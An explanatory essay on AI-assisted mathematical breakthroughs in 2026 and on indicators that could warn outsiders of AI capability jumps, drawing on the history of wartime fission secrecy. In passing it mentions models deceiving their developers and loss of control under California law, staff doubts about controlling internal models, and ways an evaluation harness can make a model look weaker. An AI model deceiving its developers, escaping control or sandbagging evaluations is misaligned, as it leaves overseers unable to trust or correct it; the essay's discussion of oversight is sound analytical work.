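The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the line at ½. If no zero lies to the right of θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly x^θ. For primes up to 10^20, that limit is about ten billion if θ is ½ and about a million billion if θ is ¾.

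On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks, one of which used an independently written checker. All four had finished by the next day and found no errors.

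| Date | Earlier public result |
|---|---|
| 1940s and 1969 | André Weil, then Sergei Stepanov by a simpler route, prove a version for another number system |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model settles Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry |
| August 2026 | Claude raises the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
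| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |

Weil's and Stepanov's proofs were a long-standing *partial success*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing the new argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. But Stepanov's method relied on something like taking derivatives, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Mathematicians had known about this route for 57 years without finding a way around the obstacle.

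The August result looks like a sudden jump in a measured trend. Mathematicians had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line by only 0.8 percentage points in 37 years, according to *突发！Claude黎曼猜想最大突破，已被人类数学家验证* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude raised it by 25.6 points at once. But the share doesn't measure how close mathematicians are to proving the Riemann hypothesis, because even proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the line, in the sense of a limiting proportion, would leave room for infinitely many exceptions.

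Anthropic said in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Two days later, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that most serious mathematicians would not even attempt such a proof.

The August result revealed more about the models than about the hypothesis. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the whole problem. Claude generated 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they found a way to combine recent papers on the spacing of zeros with one from 2000. The number theorist Youness Lamzouri soon confirmed the result with his own shorter proof. A reader in September could therefore see that a model had found a connection in published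 work that specialists had missed. By then, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had also reported that OpenAI's Astra had made progress on old problems in fields from group theory to cryptography.

Much stronger evidence about the hypothesis itself came in October. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros in a band of fixed width at the edge of the strip, whereas mathematicians could previously exclude only a region that keeps narrowing. The result was one of several hundred that OpenAI released on the same day. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, while Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) counts 706.

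Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts. In March Terence Tao, one of the most eminent mathematicians, had said that the full hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. According to Quanta Magazine, the October proof instead relied on hidden connections between familiar ideas. That weakened the main reason for thinking the full problem was far from being solved. The October proof was also a direct precursor to the full one, since Alpöge's timeline of his work begins with a technique from that day's release and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

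Forecasters on Metaculus barely reacted. Their expected date for a proof was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so an attentive forecaster would probably have named an earlier year, though still well after 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

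Broader questions about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a $1 million award each, drew similar answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel's 277 experts answered between August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the experts answered. Williams reports that superforecasters afterward gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

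Events with a 6% or 10% chance do sometimes happen, and the two forecasts are not independent errors, because both concern the same burst of progress. Some forecasts also came much closer. In November 2025, Metaculus users answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which did not ask when, put the chance at 38%. They seem to have judged what AI would be able to do better than how soon. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035 in June 2026. It requires a system to work alone and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's proof would not count, because he guided Claude for much of the way.

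The Navier–Stokes problem also had precursors. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly flowing fluid could develop infinite speeds. Scientific American describes their plan to start with the simpler equations for a fluid without friction. In 2022 that plan worked for a variant of the problem about compressible fluids, such as air. A specialist could have learned from this what a solution might look like, though water and other incompressible fluids brought extra complications.

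Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had also shown other mathematicians his own attempt at a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. His draft runs to more than 900 pages, and he says it is far from ready. If it holds up, some mathematicians had reason to think the problem was within reach, based on work that had not appeared in journals.

By the middle of October 2026, a number theorist who also followed AI could have forecast a serious attempt on the full hypothesis and named the likely method. But nothing in print showed whether the remaining gap would take weeks or decades to close. Timing was still hard to judge after the proof. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of it, betting odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to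 check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low and that the new odds are an overreaction.

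## What could warn outsiders of the next jump in AI?

Outsiders would probably get the earliest warning of the next jump in AI from measurements of models that companies have built but not released. Most of those measurements are not in the literature, and the companies largely decide what to share. Papers and public test scores are easier to get, but some of the best evidence about progress in 2026 reached the public months late, and some is still secret.

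People who look for dangerous advances in published research may miss them because researchers sometimes withhold results. About a year and a half after the discovery of fission, American physicists stopped publishing their most important work on it.

### How fission vanished from the journals

In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how this idea failed in 1939 and succeeded a year later. The urgent question in 1939 was whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who he correctly believed was working on fission, to warn him that physicists in New York might propose secrecy. Joliot's group heard nothing more for weeks, and in March it published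 evidence that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi, by then both in New York, had found the neutrons too. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. Szilard's friends persuaded leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington to support the secrecy. Joliot refused, partly because an American news service had already reported what looked like the same result. On 22 April his group estimated in *Nature* that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

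Governments could get a clear warning from that paper, and some did. It prompted the physicist George Thomson to alert the British government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and war office. Officials in both countries then began to support research on uranium.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing into 1940. That February, Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether carbon could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but gave way when a senior colleague asked. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself split.

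The secrecy still had gaps. On 15 June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, without noticing its connection to fission weapons. Other physicists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee, without government involvement, was deciding which American fission papers could be published.

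### What Flerov could infer from missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. The *Physical Review* published the finding in the summer of 1940, and no American responded. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he looked through foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

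That popular account cites no documents, but Weart's history supports its premise. By 1942 Breit's committee had been holding back papers for well over a year. The letter probably mattered less than the popular account suggests. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, so Flerov was not Stalin's only source, and perhaps not an important one.

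Flerov could notice the gap because he knew what the journals should have contained. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the first year after its discovery, and then well-known names vanished from the journals. But many American physicists had left nuclear research to work on radar, which could also have explained the silence. Flerov guessed correctly, but a reader with the same evidence could have raised a false alarm.

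He also could not learn from the silence how far the Americans had got or which methods worked. German physicists lacked Fermi's figure for carbon, so they measured it themselves. They got the wrong answer, probably because their graphite was impure, and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

Silence is less informative in AI today because leading companies have kept most details of their best models secret for years. Another missing paper would hardly stand out. But if a company published the same measurement every quarter, a missed quarter would at least prompt questions.

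### What AI companies know first

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought researchers could work out how to control these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

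OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The gap between public and internal models is real, though anonymous employees may exaggerate it. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

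The best outside look at this hidden work came from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, it interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

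METR's findings also show how late outsiders can learn of AI progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a private version of the report that it was plausible the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later. Earlier that week, Anthropic had warned in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.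 In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

Careful readers of public data could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a plot of only the released models could be read as steady progress with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are added. METR's staff knew something that outside readers did not, as Wilmut did when he heard of Willadsen's unpublished calves.

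### Six possible warning signs

The notice periods in this table are rough judgments based on the earlier cases and on how AI companies work.

| Indicator | What it measures | Notice it might give | Most similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | Several months to a year | Scores in the protein contest |
| Benchmark scores | Share of a fixed set of problems solved | Months, until the test becomes too easy | Protein scores as they neared 100 |
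| Partial success against an impossibility claim | Whether a supposed obstacle is real | Weeks to two or three years | Willadsen's cloned lambs |
| Spending on computing | Resources for training and experiments | One to three years | Cheap primers before PCR |
| Speed-up of AI research | How much faster models are improving than before | Months | Unpublished results in cloning |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text before its later training | A few months | Contact predictions for proteins |

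### Time horizons and benchmark scores

METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

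A forecaster can calculate a date from this trend, as with the protein scores. If a working month is 167 hours, going from 27 hours to a month takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach a working month in early September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in about June 2028.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, gave the same rate but predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and software rewards its successful attempts. By November 2026, METR's figure for the growth rate had not fallen.

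The measurements are less exact than the dates suggest. In a January update, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of about four months at the current pace. The trend also depended somewhat on which tasks METR included.

A larger problem is that the horizon mainly covers work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a horizon of weeks and still be poor at choosing what to research, or it could suddenly get better at choosing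 while its horizon rose steadily.

Ordinary benchmarks are simpler, but a model cannot score above 100%. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to a perfect score on an adapted setup within eight months, and that setup could then no longer show improvement. Researchers can partly avoid this by combining many tests into one scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. When models master the easier tests, the harder ones still distinguish between them. But somebody must keep adding harder tests, and a company that trains its models on similar problems can raise their scores on the index without making them much more useful.

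### When an obstacle turns out not to exist

A partial success can remove the reason for thinking something is impossible. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did this about six weeks before the full proof. The precursors of the four older AI jumps came 14 to 30 months before the jumps themselves.

To use this indicator, a reader has to record the claim and its stated reason before the claim fails. The claim also has to be specific enough to check again, as METR could do with "Models cannot design a test that METR's staff find useful" but not with "Models cannot do research." But removing one obstacle may expose another, as the cloning researchers found when they moved from mice to livestock. Companies also choose which successes to announce, so readers see too few failures to judge how often a partial success leads to a complete one.

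### Spending on computing

Companies need money and chips before they can train larger models, so spending could give the longest notice. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses revenue as an early sign of spending, since higher revenue lets a company buy more computing. By his figures, the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. That growth can change quickly. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue had risen 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second.

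Spending on computing, like the falling price of primers before PCR, shows that people can attempt more, but not what will work. It may also give no warning of a jump such as AlphaFold 2, which needed only modest computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the recent speed-up came from more efficient use of computing.

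### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps to build better AI, progress may accelerate, and forecasts based on past trends would then underestimate it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured this acceleration with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but it was very unsure.

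Even a doubling of overall progress may require a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the argument. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from methods. For overall progress to double, methods must improve faster by a factor of

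1 + 1/s

The factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra settles on roughly 10 because good ideas also get harder to find.

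Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. That agrees well with her estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate and asked for indicators that would give earlier notice.

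Other developers may be accelerating less. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index was rising steadily, and AI wrote most of its code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment.

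By late November, however, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was saying that AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or he may have meant that it helped with the work, not that it sped up overall progress. Outsiders cannot tell which without figures that DeepMind and Anthropic calculate in the same way.

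This indicator is the most relevant to a large jump, but it requires months of data, and the most important data are internal. Even specialists expected less. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, to agree on limits to AI development. They would measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to make these predictions. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The company publishes loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

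The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

Someone with access to a model's loss could learn how strong it is likely to be before its later training finishes. That might give a few months' notice, but nobody could have known from the curve alone that 0.76 would be the level at which models solved open problems. The curves published before GPT-3 had the same limitation.

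Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses too much to serve as a limit by itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training, including reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more of that training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Companies also test on different private code, so outsiders cannot compare their figures directly.

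In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses. He used models that anyone can download, so he could calculate their perplexity himself. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which it may not be, an outsider who relied on perplexity would miss about half of their progress.

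Contact predictions for proteins were useful in the same limited way, because AlphaFold 2's new design did not depend on them.

### Who can see unreleased models?

Outside evaluators can see more than readers of the literature can, though the companies decide what to show them. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its *Updates* lists tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. Such tests may give only days or weeks of notice, because a company normally requests them when it has a product to launch. Outside evaluators may never test a model that a company keeps internal.

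The assessment at Anthropic was more thorough. METR staff saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. They did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic did not offer, so they relied on records and interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Governments could afford many such assessments, but they would need to find enough qualified people whom the companies would trust with their secrets.

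In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. This is the most promising arrangement so far for early warning, provided the evaluators can publish bad news promptly. But it is voluntary, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays on limits name no outside verifier.

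State laws add some compulsory disclosure.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties; annual independent audits from 2028 |

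California's law covers unreleased models. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, and the developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, so officials may get a warning that nobody else sees. New York and Illinois also regulate the developer, not only the product it sells. An auditor in Illinois would presumably examine internal models only as far as the company's framework covers them.

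None of these laws requires a company to announce a jump in capability. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model privately proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count as an incident, nor would a doubling in the speed of research. An incident report may also come too late to serve as a warning, because something has already gone wrong.

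### False alarms, gaming and help for rivals

Frequent false alarms would make people stop listening. Even a good reader's flags are mostly wrong when true signs are rare, as in the invented list of 10,000 suggestions. Suppose a group checks 20 indicators every month and each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Its 240 readings a year would produce about 2.4 false alarms. If the group also catches one real jump that year, about 70% of its alarms are still false.

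The group could wait until two indicators gave an alarm in the same month. If the indicators were independent, two false alarms would coincide only about once every four years. AI indicators often rely on the same models and tests, so false alarms would coincide more often than that. It would be better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One unusual reading might justify a phone call to the company or a repeat of the test, either of which would waste little effort if the alarm were false.

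In 1939, Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Szilard's approach is better when a precaution is easy to take and a missed warning would be disastrous, but it is harder to defend when the precaution is to halt an industry.

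Companies may also improve an indicator without changing what it is supposed to measure, for example by altering the private code on which they calculate perplexity. They could also put more effort into training whose effects the loss does not capture, or make a model look weaker by testing it with a poor harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Changing the harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Evaluators can make indicators harder to distort by writing secret tests, running them themselves and comparing several indicators.

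The most serious objection is that a warning can speed up rivals. Joliot's April 1939 paper alerted governments and helped start their uranium programmes. Fermi's figure for carbon, a single measurement, would have helped German physicists a great deal. Anthropic gave METR a similar reason for its redactions, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where the company stood.

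That is a good reason to keep methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding results, such as a 1.9-times speed-up. Such a figure may encourage a rival by showing that faster progress is possible, but it does not show how to achieve it. Companies could give more sensitive evidence to a few evaluators or officials and publish only the conclusion, as METR did. The public then has to trust people whose reasoning it cannot check, so more than one organisation should see the evidence.

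### A dated and scored watch list

A watch list would turn these indicators into forecasts that people can check. Each entry needs an event, a deadline, a probability and a response, all written down in advance. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Response if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports a time horizon of at least 216 hours for a public model on checkable tasks | 30 June 2027 | 10% | Ask the leading companies for results from their unreleased models |
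| An outside evaluator with internal data finds that a company other than Anthropic is improving its models at least 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025 | 31 December 2027 | 40% | Have a second evaluator examine the withheld evidence |
| METR's staff judge at least one AI-designed test of AI to be useful | 31 December 2027 | 70% | Test whether models can also choose good research questions |

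The first threshold is meant to catch a jump rather than ordinary progress. On trend, the time horizon would double about twice between late November 2026 and the end of June 2027, from 27 hours to about 108. A result of 216 hours would be one doubling ahead of that trend. The second entry would show whether the acceleration at Anthropic is spreading, and the third concerns a weakness that the time horizon does not measure.

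The organisers could grade each forecast with the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the first event failed to happen and the other two happened, the scores would be 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09, for an average of about 0.15. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Three entries are far too few to distinguish skill from luck, so a useful list would need dozens, with new ones added every few months.

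Forecasters also learn from seeing whether their predictions were too bold or too cautious. Cotra recorded her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, written the following month, she reported that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Publishing them with a date kept her from later misremembering them as bolder than they were.

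The organisers should mark an entry "withheld" if the results needed to judge it are never published. If they marked it "no", a company could make a warning look like a false alarm by refusing to publish. The organisers could also count the "withheld" entries each year to see whether outsiders were becoming less able to follow the field, as Flerov was when papers on fission stopped appearing.
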